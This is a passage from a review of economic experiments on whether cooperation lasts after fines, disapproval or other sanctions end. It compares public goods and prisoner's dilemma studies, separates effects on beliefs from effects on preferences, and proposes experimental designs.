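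These groups gave an average of 19.3, 18.2 and 16.0 tokens out of 40 in the three parts. Their second-part average was 94 percent of their first-part average, whereas Lefebvre and Stenger's control, which had no break, fell from 7.3 tokens to 3.0. If a break had let this control keep 94 percent as well, it would have given 6.9 tokens in rounds 16 to 30. The average after-effect over those rounds would then shrink from +5.9 to +2.0 for monetary punishment and go from +2.1 to −1.8 for non-monetary punishment. The two games differ too much for these to be serious estimates, but they illustrate how much the after-effects could depend on a control group with a break, which Lefebvre and Stenger didn't have.

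Cooperation can also rise after a restart outside the laboratory. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 borrowing groups in Sierra Leone whose members lost access to credit if the group failed to repay in full. Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of each instalment paid on time fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month, then rose by 4.24 points when the new loan began. The rules and membership hardly changed, but staff reminded borrowers of their obligations before each loan, so the reminder may have contributed to the rise along with the fresh start. Repayment also declined faster after each successive restart. An authority that ends a sanction with a public announcement could produce a similar short-lived rise.

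### An after-effect that survives the right control

Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, used both kinds of control. Seven control groups in Valencia played 20 rounds without a break, and six played ten rounds followed by a surprise restart. Other groups played their first ten rounds under a threat that the lowest-earning third of groups would drop out of the game. The threatened groups contributed 92 percent of their endowment, while the controls contributed 35 percent.

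The threat did not apply in the next ten rounds, but the surviving groups still gave 62 percent, compared with 25 percent in the controls. They gave more than either kind of control, so a restart can't explain all of the difference. But their contributions fell from 85 percent at the start of these rounds to 28 percent at the end, and by round 20 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Only two of the eight surviving groups still gave more than half.

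Because the least successful groups had left, the remaining groups may have been more cooperative from the start. This probably explains little of their lead, since the groups that dropped out had behaved much like those that stayed. A more serious limitation is that the threat was aimed at whole groups, and such a threat may unite members in a way that fining individuals does not.

The two sets of controls differed significantly only in round 11. That suggests that the restart effect fades sooner than the figures from Brandts and colleagues indicate, although six or seven groups provide only weak evidence. Mizuno and Shimizu's controls also heard an announcement halfway through, which may help explain why the after-effect in that experiment was only +1.95 tokens.

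### Whether rewards last longer than punishment

Lefebvre and Stenger write in their abstract that rewards have "much stronger persistent effects than sanctions", but Result 2 in the body of the article is that monetary punishment has the most persistent effect of the four incentives. The figures support Result 2. Over rounds 16 to 30, groups gave an average of 8.9 tokens after monetary punishment, 8.2 after non-monetary rewards, 7.5 after monetary rewards and 5.1 after non-monetary punishment. Monetary punishment also ranked first in their regression for these rounds.

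The abstract's claim in favor of rewards holds only if the two punishments are averaged together. Rewards then lead by 7.9 tokens to 7.0, because the weak performance of disapproval points pulls the punishment average down. In the last five rounds, which are the best evidence of persistence, the groups that had used monetary punishment gave 7.4 tokens, and the two sets that had used rewards gave 5.0 and 4.7. Just after withdrawal, rewards had a considerable lead over the same-age control, of 6.0 tokens for monetary rewards and 7.4 for non-monetary ones, but that lead had more than halved by the end. Neither reward had a significant effect when compared with the control's first 15 rounds.

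The case for rewards also relies on differences between individuals. After withdrawal, people who had received many reward points gave more, which Lefebvre and Stenger call delayed reciprocity, and people who had received many punishment points gave less. But players reward generous members and punish free-riders, so the points partly reflect how generous people already were. When Lefebvre and Stenger took earlier contributions into account, low contributors who had received more monetary punishment gave more afterwards, while those who had received more disapproval gave less. Even this adjusted comparison is not an experiment, because the points were not assigned at random.

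Lefebvre and Stenger tested whether the results depended on timing in three smaller conditions, each with 20 people in five groups, using only monetary rewards. In two of these conditions, the rewards lasted 10 or 20 rounds instead of 15, followed by 15 rounds without them. Contributions stayed significantly above the control's in both. If the rewards had been building a habit, one would expect a longer reward phase to leave a stronger habit, whereas a restart should raise contributions by about the same amount whatever came before. But five groups per condition are too few to show that the length made no difference.

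In the third condition, players did not know how many rounds remained once the rewards had ended. They still gave more than the control groups, but the difference was no longer significant. This is a little surprising, because players could not identify a last round in which free-riding was clearly safe. However, rewards had worked less well in these groups even while available, so there was less cooperation to preserve. The control groups knew when their game would end, so this is the least well-matched comparison in the experiment.

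### Groups that decay before they meet the sanction

A group's history before a sanction can also affect the result. Herrmann and colleagues had students play first without punishment and then with it, and Istanbul was one of the places where punishment did not significantly raise contributions. In *The Seeds of Success*, Gürdal, Torul and Yahşi (2023) ran the game at the same Istanbul university but had each group play only one version, with 15 groups per version.

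| Istanbul, tokens out of 20 | First round with punishment | All ten rounds with punishment | All ten rounds without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment after a decayed game | 6.5 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| Punishment from the start | 9.1 | 10.9 | 6.1 |

Groups that had punishment from the start contributed significantly more than groups without it (p = 0.019), and their contributions rose to about 12 tokens by the last round. The difference probably arose because students in the earlier study had just watched cooperation collapse and expected little from each other. Seven of the 16 groups in that study gave less than a quarter of their tokens in their first round with punishment, compared with 2 of the 15 groups that had punishment from the start.

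Groups that start with low contributions have difficulty raising them. Gürdal and colleagues simulated players who adjusted their contributions by simple rules estimated from the data, and the simulation reproduced most groups' paths from their first-round contributions alone. Still, the comparison between the two studies is not randomized, and other things may have changed in the years between them. In some places, punishment also works after contributions have decayed without it. Students in Boston started at 16 tokens when punishment was introduced, although they too had first played without it.

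Some experiments begin with an unsanctioned phase, while others impose the sanction from round 1. An unsanctioned opening phase may leave people less cooperative when the sanction ends, so there is less cooperation to lose or preserve. It also adds another possible restart, when the sanction is introduced. Two experiments with the same fine could therefore find different after-effects even if the fine changed people in the same way.

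### What a decisive experiment would need

An experimenter could separate these influences in the laboratory. The design would have to meet the following conditions.

1. Chance decides which groups face the sanction, and all groups come from the same pool of people at the same time.
2. There are two never-sanctioned controls. One plays straight through. The other pauses when the sanction ends elsewhere and hears the same announcement, apart from the words about the sanction. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, describe a control of this second kind, which stopped after ten rounds and then resumed under unchanged rules.
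3. Some sanctioned groups pause but keep the sanction. A break may do less for groups that already contribute a lot, and these groups would show how much less.
4. Half the groups face the sanction from round 1 and the other half after an unsanctioned phase, with matching breaks in the controls.
5. Everyone has the same information about when the game ends. The phase after withdrawal lasts at least 15 rounds, and the analysis reports its early and late rounds separately.
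6. Every group plays to the end, whatever it earned.
7. Only some groups have to predict what others will give, since the question itself may dampen the restart effect.
8. The experimenter names the main comparison before collecting data, including whether persistence means the average after withdrawal or the level in the final rounds.
9. There are enough groups. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions takes about 64 groups in each. Four conditions and two orders would then require 512 groups, or 2,048 players, which is feasible given that Alsobay and Rand recruited 7,100.

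## Whether enforcement changes beliefs or preferences

Even when players cooperate more after sanctions end than a suitable control group does, the effect can be fragile. Enforcement may have changed their beliefs, so that they expect others to contribute more, or their preferences, so that they contribute more at any given level of others' contributions. A few defections can undo a change in beliefs, but a change in preferences should persist after defections and when players are grouped with strangers.

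Telling players what others will contribute can help show whether a fine changed their beliefs or their preferences. The average player in Fischbacher and Gächter's study would contribute 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token expected from the others. Suppose that after a fine ends, formerly fined players contribute 8 tokens and never-fined players contribute 5. The formerly fined players might expect about 7 tokens more from the others, or they might be willing to give 3 tokens more whatever the others do. If both groups then learned that the others would give only 2 tokens, everyone would give about 1.8 if the fine had changed only beliefs, but the formerly fined players would still give about 4.8 if it had changed preferences.

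### A fine drawn by lot

Two papers by Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet report opposite effects of a past fine in the same experiment. *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation* (2018) covers only the later part of the experiment and finds that a past fine raises cooperation. The main result of *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law* (2019), that a past fine lowers cooperation, comes from the early part.

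Forty-six people, mostly students, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas at the École Polytechnique in France. In each round, players earned the following amounts.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 40 | 12 |
| Defect | 60 | 35 |

After each round, there was a three-in-four chance of another round with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Players then moved to a new, randomly chosen partner and learned nothing about that person's past. Each person played about 20 matches. At the start of each match, the computer decided with equal probability whether players would be fined 10 units for each round in which they defected. Because the fine was assigned at random, players had no reason to read it as a sign that the group was uncooperative or that the experimenter distrusted them. They could learn about the group only from what their partners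 did.

Galbiati and colleagues analysed only the choice in the first round of each match, and mainly matches in which players either always defected or cooperated until the partner defected. The expected earnings from those two strategies are easy to calculate. Without the fine, defecting earns 5 units more than cooperating over a match against a cooperator and 23 more against a defector. With the fine, cooperating earns 35 units more than defecting against a cooperator and 13 less against a defector, so cooperating has higher expected earnings if the partner's chance of cooperating is above 27 percent.

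Expectations therefore matter much more under a fine. If a player becomes 10 percentage points more confident that the partner will cooperate, cooperating becomes 4.8 units more attractive with the fine, but only 1.8 units more attractive without it.

### Late matches: cooperation passes from partner to partner

After the thirteenth match, participants cooperated more when their previous match had a fine. When the current match had no fine, the cooperation rate was 0.17 if the previous match had one and 0.14 if it didn't. When the current match had a fine, the rates were 0.52 and 0.41. In the statistical analysis, a fine in the previous match added about 5 percentage points to cooperation, and a fine in the current match added about 36.

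Nearly all of this ran through the previous partner's behaviour. The table shows the share of players who cooperated.

| Late matches | Previous partner defected | Previous partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| No fine before, none now | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Fine before, none now | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| No fine before, fine now | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Fine before, fine now | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A cooperative previous partner raised cooperation by about 13 points. After controlling for this, Galbiati and colleagues found that the past fine added only 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant. So the fine mattered because people under a fine were more likely to meet a cooperative partner, which made them more likely to cooperate with the next one. The researchers call this an indirect spillover.

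Fines also affected people who had not faced them personally. Players cooperated 5.6 points more if their previous partner had faced a fine in the match before that, while a fine that they had faced themselves two matches earlier had no detectable effect. Galbiati and colleagues describe this as a snowball effect, in which a fine in one match raises cooperation in a chain of later ones. They conclude that the effect was entirely due to the partner's cooperation, because it stopped being significant once they controlled for how the partner had behaved. But the estimate only fell from 5.6 points to 4.4, so the data are a weak basis for saying how the effect passed from one player to the next.

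They attribute the chain to reciprocity towards third parties, in which someone who has been treated well feels good and is kinder to the next person. That would be a short-lived change in preferences. The explanation assumes that after thirteen matches players had nothing left to learn about the group. If they were still learning, a cooperative partner could instead have led them to expect more cooperation from others, which would produce the same choices.

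### Early matches: what a fine conceals

In the first seven matches, players cooperated less if their previous match had a fine. When the current match also had a fine, the cooperation rate was 0.38 for these players and 0.54 for those whose previous match had none. When the current match had no fine, the rates were 0.23 and 0.25.

This may seem odd because partners cooperated about twice as often under a fine, and meeting a cooperative partner made players more cooperative. But players responded less favourably to the same act when a partner had done it under a fine.

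| Early matches | Previous match without a fine | Previous match with a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Previous partner cooperated | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Previous partner defected | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Galbiati and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of learning. Players don't know whether their group has a strong or a weak taste for cooperation, and they revise their beliefs after each match. As in the Bayesian example of true cooperators and opportunists, cooperation under a fine is weak evidence of goodwill, but defection is strong evidence against it because the partner defected despite the fine.

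In the Bayesian example, a fine left average trust unchanged because the players' starting assumptions were correct. The players in the experiment seem to have started out too optimistic. Cooperation under a fine fell from 69 percent in the first match to 41 percent in the thirteenth, and the fines probably helped them find out sooner how uncooperative the group was. In a cooperative group, according to the published version of *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law* (2025), enforcement would instead do harm by slowing the discovery that others are willing to cooperate.

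The model also fits the difference between the two drops. Lower expectations should matter most where a fine is in force, and cooperation fell by 16 points there, compared with 2 points where there was no fine.

Galbiati and colleagues also counted what each player had seen in the previous five matches, regardless of order. Compared with seeing one defection without a fine, seeing one act of cooperation without a fine raised the player's own cooperation by about 10 percent (9.2 percentage points before rounding). Seeing cooperation under a fine raised it by only 5 percent, and seeing defection under a fine lowered it by 3 percent.

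### How well the two results fit together

The two papers are compatible if learning dominates at the start and fades as players get to know the group. A fine on a new group hides information that its members need, or reveals bad news sooner. Members of a settled group already know most of this, so the main remaining effect is the benefit of meeting people who cooperate. The after-effect would then depend on how long the group has played together when the sanction starts, and many withdrawal experiments last only 10 or 20 rounds. The learning account would predict the negative after-effect in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, where generous groups faced an incentive from the first round.

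Separating learning from reciprocity in the same data requires an assumption. Galbiati and colleagues assume that people weigh information from each recent match equally, while the good feeling from a kind partner fades quickly. Their late-match figures only partly fit this assumption. Cooperation by the latest partner added 12.6 points, by the partner before 10.9, and by the one before that 3.9, so the effect fades, but only slightly over the first step.

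The papers also differ on how much the past fine and the previous partner's behaviour each matter. In the late matches, the previous partner's behaviour explained nearly all of the effect, with nearly none due to the past fine. When the later paper used matches from the whole experiment and controlled for the five-match history, the past fine added 5 points, and the latest partner's cooperation had no effect beyond being counted in that history. This looks more like learning than a passing good mood. But when an alternative method used late matches to estimate the spillovers and isolate learning in early matches, cooperation under a fine seemed to lower players' opinion of the group, which the model rules out.

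These results could easily shift because the sample is small. The 46 people came in three sessions, and everyone in a session affects everyone else, so in one sense there are only three independent observations. When the researchers recalculated their margins of error to allow for this, the effect of unforced cooperation remained significant, but the effect of cooperation under a fine lost significance with the strictest controls. Each session had about 15 people and each player had about 20 matches, so players must have met some partners again without knowing it. Kindness passed from player to player could therefore have come back to the person who started it. The session also ended after about 15 minutes of play, so the late matches leave out anyone whose matches ran long.

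Above all, nobody asked the players what they expected. Both papers infer beliefs from choices, and choices are what beliefs and preferences jointly produce.

### Two games at once, one of them enforced

In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) examined whether enforcement changes beliefs or preferences. In their main experiment, 272 students in Maastricht and Zurich played two identical public goods games side by side for 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each round, students received 20 tokens for each game, and each token contributed returned half a token to every group member. In some groups, one of the games had a rule that anyone who contributed fewer than 20 tokens lost all their income from that game for the round. Control groups played both games without the rule.

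The rule worked almost perfectly where it applied, with contributions averaging 19.95 tokens. In the other game, the same groups gave an average of 12.5 tokens and the controls 9.2. This spillover of 3.4 tokens is 30 percent as large as the rule's direct effect of 11.1. The share of people who gave anything hardly changed, at 78 percent compared with 76 percent, so the rule did not lead free-riders to contribute in that game. The spillover came from people who would have given something anyway and now gave more.

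When the required minimum was the lowest level any group member voted for, the spillover was similar, at 3.1 tokens. But in groups that decided by majority vote between a minimum of 20 and none, it was only 0.7 tokens and not statistically significant. Those groups nearly always chose 20 and contributed almost everything in the enforced game, so a lot of practice at cooperating was not enough to produce a spillover. Engl and colleagues have no firm explanation. They ran the majority-vote sessions at least a year after the control sessions, so differences between the participants may partly explain the result.

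All these spillovers occurred while the rule was still in force elsewhere in the experiment, so they are not after-effects of its withdrawal. Students then played two one-off games without enforcement, one with the same group and one with strangers. In each game, they chose a contribution, estimated what the others would give, and filled in a contribution table like the one in Fischbacher and Gächter's study. They had done the same before the 20 rounds. The average entry in this table measures conditional cooperation separately from expectations.

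| Tokens out of 20 | Before | After, same group | After, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, no rule | 11.37 | 6.95 | 8.65 |
| Contribution, imposed rule | 11.40 | 10.40 | 10.30 |
| Expected from others, no rule | 11.88 | 8.14 | 9.78 |
| Expected from others, imposed rule | 11.98 | 11.41 | 11.74 |
| Average table entry, no rule | 7.86 | 5.63 | 5.76 |
| Average table entry, imposed rule | 8.48 | 7.60 | 7.64 |

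With the same group, the after-effect on contributions was about 3.4 tokens. With strangers, it was less than half that, and was statistically significant only for the rule that groups had set by their lowest vote, not for the imposed rule. Expectations and table entries were significantly higher after the imposed rule in both games. In the published version, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) therefore name both beliefs and preferences as likely causes.

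We can roughly estimate how much of the difference in contributions may be due to beliefs and how much to preferences. Relative to their starting levels, the students who had played under the rule ended up expecting 3.2 tokens more from their own group than the controls did. At Fischbacher and Gächter's rate of 0.425 tokens contributed per token expected, that would raise contributions by 1.3 tokens. Their table entries, which reflect preferences, rose by about another 1.3 tokens relative to the controls'. With strangers, the part due to beliefs shrinks to 0.8 while the part due to preferences stays at 1.3. These sums are off from the actual differences by half a token or more, and the rate comes from a different experiment. But beliefs carried over to strangers less well than preferences did, as expected if beliefs are partly about particular people.

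The effect is "positive" only relative to the controls. Students who had played under the imposed rule gave slightly less than they had at the start and entered slightly lower amounts in their tables, while the controls declined much further. Both groups had the same break before the one-off games, so this is still a real after-effect, but it may be mostly because the rule spared students some of the disappointment of watching cooperation collapse.

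The games with strangers provide limited evidence for two reasons. Everyone in a session had played under the same conditions, so the strangers had also played under the rule, and participants were right to expect more from them. Each of these games also lasted only one round, which is too short to show whether the higher contributions would have continued after participants met a few free-riders.

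### Why a rule raised expectations in one experiment and lowered them in another

The early matches in France and the removal experiments by Mulder and colleagues suggest that enforcement makes people expect less of others. Engl and colleagues found the reverse, plausibly because their players also saw the same partners show goodwill every round in a game without a rule. When a fine covers everything people do together, they cannot see whether others would cooperate without it.

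The rule may also have helped by raising students' expectations of others. Before anyone had contributed, students facing the imposed rule expected others to contribute 12.4 tokens in the unenforced game, compared with 11.3 among the controls. This difference is only marginally significant, but it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if people took a rule as a sign that others won't cooperate.

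Still, the higher expectations did not become general trust. In the published experiment, participants played trust games after the public goods games, and the American Economic Association's *Beyond institutional enforcement* (2021) reports that the increased cooperation did not lead to more trust in these later games. If the rule had improved people's opinion of others in general, they should have been more willing to hand money to someone who could keep it. Perhaps they had only learned how much people tend to give in public goods games.

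*Institutional Quality, Culture, and Norms of Cooperation* (Cassar, d'Adda and Grosjean, 2014) found that trust depended on the kind of enforcement people had experienced. In the experiment, 346 people in Italy and Kosovo traded in a market where they could cheat. After ten rounds without enforcement, some played ten more under impartial enforcement, and others played ten under a partial system modelled on closed networks such as the Mafia. Everyone also played an unenforced trust game before and after. Trust was 12 to 18 percent higher after impartial enforcement than after partial enforcement, and trustworthiness was 20 to 31 percent higher.

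As in Bohnet and Huck's trust experiment, higher expectations explain the difference in trust more easily than the larger difference in trustworthiness, which suggests that more than beliefs changed. But every group had enforcement at some point, so the impartial system may have made people more trusting and trustworthy, or the partial one may have made them less so.

### What would separate the two channels

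There is strong evidence that enforcement affects beliefs, but the direction depends on what players can see. Beliefs about the other players also clearly matter once a sanction ends, as in Posten and colleagues' experiments with messages of trust. The evidence on preferences comes from fewer studies and mostly suggests a modest positive effect. It includes the tables that Engl and colleagues collected and results from dictator games, where the giver doesn't need to predict what anyone else will do. Peysakhovich and Rand found larger gifts in these games after long repeated games, and Stagnaro and colleagues found larger gifts after a fine. None of these measures shows the lasting damage to people's own motives that crowding-out implies, though none of the experiments compared a weak fine with a strong one.

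An experimenter could separate beliefs from preferences more directly by controlling what players know after the sanction ends. The experimenter would match both formerly sanctioned players and never-sanctioned controls with strangers from both backgrounds, and tell them truthfully what those strangers had already contributed. Everyone would then have the same expectations, and any remaining difference in contributions would be due to preferences. Including some strangers who had contributed very little would test whether the difference persists with uncooperative partners, and running the game for 10 or 15 rounds would show how long it lasts.

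The learning account needs a different test, because the fine in the French experiment changed both how often partners cooperated and what players could infer from that cooperation. An experimenter could select partners' moves from earlier sessions so that all players saw the same number of cooperative acts, but only some saw them under a fine. If the players who saw them under a fine later cooperated less with new partners than the others did, the cause would have to be the fine and not the partners' behaviour. Asking some of the players how much cooperation they expected from new partners would show whether their beliefs had changed too.

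## Whether the kind of sanction and the way it ends matter

Fines, expressions of disapproval and rules that a group votes for can all raise contributions. But players may draw different conclusions from each about what the others will do once it is gone. The way a sanction ends could also affect what they expect. An authority can drop it without comment, blame a technical fault or announce that people no longer need it.

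Experimenters have compared many kinds of sanction, but often without removing any of them. Those experiments show which kinds work while in force, but give only weak evidence about what happens afterward. The best evidence on withdrawal concerns what people are told when a sanction ends.

### Money or disapproval

A player who fines a free-rider takes money from them and also expresses disapproval. *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (Masclet, Noussair and colleagues, 2003) separated the two. Students at Purdue University and in Lyon played Fehr and Gächter's game in fixed groups for three blocks of ten rounds, and could sanction each other only in the middle block. In 12 groups, punishment points reduced the target's income, as in the original game. In 11 other groups, players could give the same number of points, but the points were free to assign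 and only expressed disapproval.

Average contributions rose from 6.0 tokens to 11.1 with monetary punishment and from 6.6 to 9.0 with disapproval. The two worked about equally well for the first five rounds of sanctions, but by the last round with sanctions, the groups with monetary punishment were contributing significantly more. In the final block, without sanctions, average contributions fell in all 23 groups, and the two kinds of group no longer differed significantly.

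We can learn little about the after-effect from the fall in contributions alone, because contributions usually decay and no groups played all 30 rounds without ever facing sanctions. Comparing the two kinds of sanction is more useful, and it gives no sign that taking people's money did more lasting harm or good than expressing disapproval. With about a dozen groups of each kind, though, only a large difference would have been detectable.

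While the sanctions were available, players who received even one monetary point tended to give more in the next round. Disapproval raised average contributions only among players who received more than 15 of the possible 30 points, which is more than any one group member could assign. So one group member can discipline a free-rider with fines, but disapproval seems to require near agreement within the group.

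*What makes a sanction “stick”?* reports a more encouraging result for disapproval. Its 84 student participants played in groups of four and received 4 euros each round. The experimenters multiplied the group's contributions by 1.5 and divided them equally, so a player earned 2.50 euros more by keeping everything than by contributing everything. After each of the first six rounds, some players could fine any group member 1 euro at no cost to themselves. Others could only express disapproval, and a control group could do neither.

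In the seventh round, players in the sanctioned groups saw an error message, part of a staged crash. The experimenter restarted the program and told them that a malfunction had disabled the sanctions, and everyone then played three more rounds. The table shows average contributions in euros.

| | Six rounds with sanction | Three rounds after | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | 3.18 | 1.45 | 0.79 |
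| Disapproval | 2.55 | 1.90 | 1.56 |
| Control | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Fines produced higher contributions than disapproval while the sanctions were available, but disapproval had the larger effect after they were withdrawn. By the last round, the groups that had used fines were no longer significantly above the control, while those that had used disapproval gave nearly three times as much as the control. The crash may have acted as a restart for the sanctioned groups and so exaggerated both after-effects, but it can't explain the difference between them because both sets of groups went through it.

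This result is less certain than the statistics make it look. The analysis treats the 84 students as independent, but group members saw each other's contributions every round, and there were only about seven groups in each condition. The control groups also gave unusually little from the start, about a fifth of their money, which makes any sanctioned group look generous by comparison.

Lefebvre and Stenger found the opposite ranking, with higher contributions after monetary punishment than after disapproval. Masclet and colleagues' result falls between the other two, so the three experiments don't support a general rule about which sanction's effect lasts longer.

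*What makes a sanction “stick”?* suggests two reasons why disapproval had a lasting effect there but not in Masclet and colleagues' experiment. One is that its groups had a sanction from the first round and so never settled into a low level of contributions. But Lefebvre and Stenger's groups also had a sanction from the first round, and those that had used disapproval still fared badly. The other reason is that the sanction ended because of a crash. When experimenters lift a sanction deliberately, players may conclude that free-riding is now acceptable, but a malfunction gives them no reason to think so. This difference should matter most in groups where players had been contributing to avoid disapproval rather than a fine. The explanation is plausible but untested, because none of the three experiments compared a crash with a deliberate withdrawal.

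Even if the result is right, it applies only to short gaps in enforcement. *What makes a sanction "stick"?* predicts that disapproval can keep a group cooperating through brief lapses, but that the norm will eventually vanish if nobody objects to free-riding any more.

### Sanctions that a group chooses

People may accept a sanction more readily if they chose it, and by voting for it they show each other that they want cooperation. Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, tested this with 102 students at the University of St. Gallen, who played in groups of three and received 20 tokens each. Every contributed token returned half a token to each member, so a player who kept all 20 ended up 10 tokens better off than by contributing them. A rule required everyone to contribute all 20. The penalty for breaking it was 4 tokens in the mild version and 14 in the severe one. The experimenters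 imposed the rule on some students and let others decide by majority vote whether to have it. The table shows contributions as a share of the maximum.

| | Imposed | Group voted for it | Group voted against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 4 tokens | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| Fine of 14 tokens | 93% | 96% | 15% |

With no rule and no vote, students contributed 30 percent, so an imposed fine of 4 tokens made little difference, and the difference was not statistically significant. The same fine worked much better after a group had voted for it, even though a selfish player would still have gained 6 tokens by paying it rather than contributing.

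Tyran and Feld tested whether groups that vote for a fine contribute more only because they contain more cooperative people. They had the students decide how much they would contribute under each possible result of the vote. Contributions depended much more on the result than on how the student had voted. Students who had voted against the mild fine gave 68 percent if it passed and 23 percent if it failed, while those who had voted for it gave 62 percent and 17 percent.

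The vote mattered because it affected what students expected from each other. They expected the other two members of their group to contribute about a quarter of the maximum when neither had voted for the fine, and about 95 percent when both had. Conditional cooperators would respond to the higher expectation by contributing more themselves.

The students played only once, so the experiment had no withdrawal phase, but it gives some reason to hope that cooperation would last after a fine is withdrawn. A fine of 4 tokens was too small to make contributing profitable, so most of the cooperation in groups that had voted for it must have come from something else, such as confidence in the other members. Removing the fine would leave that confidence intact unless players saw the removal as a bad sign. They could see a vote to repeal the fine that way if they took it to mean that the others wanted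 to free-ride.

Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2008), in *Choosing the carrot or the stick?*, also found a large benefit from choice. Groups of four could vote to add punishment or reward to a ten-round public goods game, or to leave it unchanged. They contributed considerably more under an arrangement they had chosen than other groups did when the experimenters imposed the same arrangement. Groups kept their choice for all ten rounds, so this experiment had no withdrawal phase either.

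Sutter and colleagues' results also suggest that authorities will seldom be able to combine punishment with the benefit of letting groups choose. Punishment raised contributions more effectively than reward, but groups rarely voted for it. They nearly always chose reward when each token spent on punishing or rewarding changed the other player's earnings by three tokens, and preferred to have neither when each token changed those earnings by only one.

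In *Why feed the Leviathan?*, Guillen, Schwieren and Staffiero (2007) had groups play seven rounds with central punishment. The punishment then ended automatically for some groups, while others voted on whether to keep it. Every group that voted chose to remove it. Over the next seven rounds, both sets of groups contributed far more than baseline groups that had played all 14 rounds without punishment.

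A vote to abolish a sanction therefore does not necessarily look like a vote for free-riding. Contributions also stayed high when the sanction was removed automatically, so groups did not need a vote to keep cooperating.

The game helps to explain why. Guillen and colleagues used a step-level public good, which the group receives only if total contributions reach a threshold. A player whose contribution is needed to reach the threshold can gain by giving, so cooperation can sustain itself once a sanction has started it, much as in Brandts and Cooper's firms. In the standard public goods game, where a player always earns more by free-riding, a vote might not be enough to sustain cooperation. Engl and colleagues found almost no spillover to a second game when groups had adopted their rule by majority vote, even with a sanction still in force.

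### Enforcers who profit

People may also respond to what they believe about the punisher's motives. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, one player received 20 dollars and chose whether to keep it all or give half to a second player. A third player could then take 5 or 10 dollars from the first. The experimenters paid some third players a bonus each time they punished.

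In a one-off version with 950 participants, unpaid punishers had no detectable effect on sharing compared with having no punisher. Paid punishers lowered the odds that a player would share by about a third.

In the 12-round version, the chance of punishment gave players a slightly stronger incentive to share with paid punishers than with unpaid ones, so a weaker incentive does not explain this result. Paid punishers punished 72 percent of players who kept everything and 23 percent of those who shared, while unpaid punishers punished 51 percent and 8 percent. Sharing therefore reduced a player's chance of punishment by 49 percentage points with a paid punisher and by 43 with an unpaid one. Yet sharing held steady when punishers were unpaid and dropped sharply when they were paid. The drop began in the first round with paid punishers, before anyone had experienced how they behaved.

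Players seem to have suspected that a punisher who earned money by punishing would punish them whatever they did. In another experiment, a computer program punished every selfish choice and no fair one for eight rounds. Sharing rose over time, but players who believed their punisher was paid continued to share less than the others. This difference mostly disappeared when the rules prevented punishers from punishing anyone who had shared.

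Players in these experiments were never without a punisher once one had been introduced. In the 12-round game, players switched between paid and unpaid punishers after four rounds, and the order made no difference to the main results. This hints that a profit-seeking punisher does no lasting damage once someone without that motive takes over, but it doesn't show how people would behave with no punisher. If players learn from punishment that selfishness is wrong, they should learn less from someone who appears to punish for money, and cooperation should fall further when punishment ends.

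### Rules that stay after the sanction goes

An authority can stop enforcing a rule without repealing it. People who have come to respect the rule might keep following it, and people who only want to match others might expect them to.

Unenforced rules do not seem to increase cooperation much. Tyran and Feld tested something close to an unenforced rule, an obligation backed by a fine too small to deter a selfish player. When the experimenters imposed the fine, contributions rose by a statistically insignificant 8 percentage points. Posten and colleagues also cite an experiment by Galbiati and Vertova to support the view that obligations usually have limited effect without sanctions.

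A rule can work well for a while if the authority explains and repeats it. After ten ordinary rounds, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit told groups of four that they should contribute all ten of their tokens every round, and explained that everyone would double their money if they all did. Nobody enforced the rule. Some groups with fixed members played 20 more rounds and heard the message read aloud every fourth round. Their earnings imply that they contributed about 94 percent of the maximum at the start and about 24 percent at the end.

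An earlier version of the experiment continued for ten rounds after the message, which the experimenters read aloud before every round. In the last round, fixed groups gave roughly 36 percent, compared with 10 percent in control groups that had paused at the same point but heard no message. So the appeal still had some effect, but most of the initial cooperation had gone.

None of these players had faced a sanction before hearing the message, so this was not a withdrawal experiment. A group that has followed a rule under enforcement might keep to it longer because its members have seen that everyone can comply. Or they might take the rule less seriously once the authority stops punishing people who break it. Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question, because their groups faced either a fine or a moral appeal that management never retracted, and none faced a fine followed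 by an appeal.

A related experiment removed the rule as well as its enforcement. *Push, don't nudge* (d'Adda, Capraro and Tavoni) compared two firm measures with two nudges, which change how a choice is presented but not the options or payoffs. Online participants divided 20 cents with a stranger under one of these four measures or none. One firm measure required them to give at least half. The other returned half of the gift to anyone who gave at least half. One nudge pre-selected a gift of half on the screen, and the other was a message that about half of earlier givers had given half or more.

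All four measures then ended. Some participants played the dictator game again with a new partner. Others played a form of the prisoner's dilemma in which they could give away up to 10 cents and the partner received double. The table shows the average share given.

| | With the measure | Later dictator game | Later prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 26.7% | 27.8% | 55.6% |
| Half pre-selected | 28.2% | 27.9% | 52.7% |
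| Information about others | 32.3% | 32.7% | 56.2% |
| Rebate | 46.1% | 35.6% | 60.7% |
| Minimum of half | 55.3% | 36.0% | 58.4% |

After the minimum ended, people still gave about 8 percentage points more than those who had never faced any measure. The rebate had an after-effect of about the same size. The two after-effects were statistically significant together, but only marginally so separately. In the prisoner's dilemma, no measure had a significant after-effect.

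This is modest evidence against crowding-out, under which the nudges should have done better because they leave people free to choose. But the nudges had barely changed behaviour, so there was little effect that could last. Also, neither firm measure was a sanction in the usual sense, because one made stingy gifts impossible and the other rewarded generous ones.

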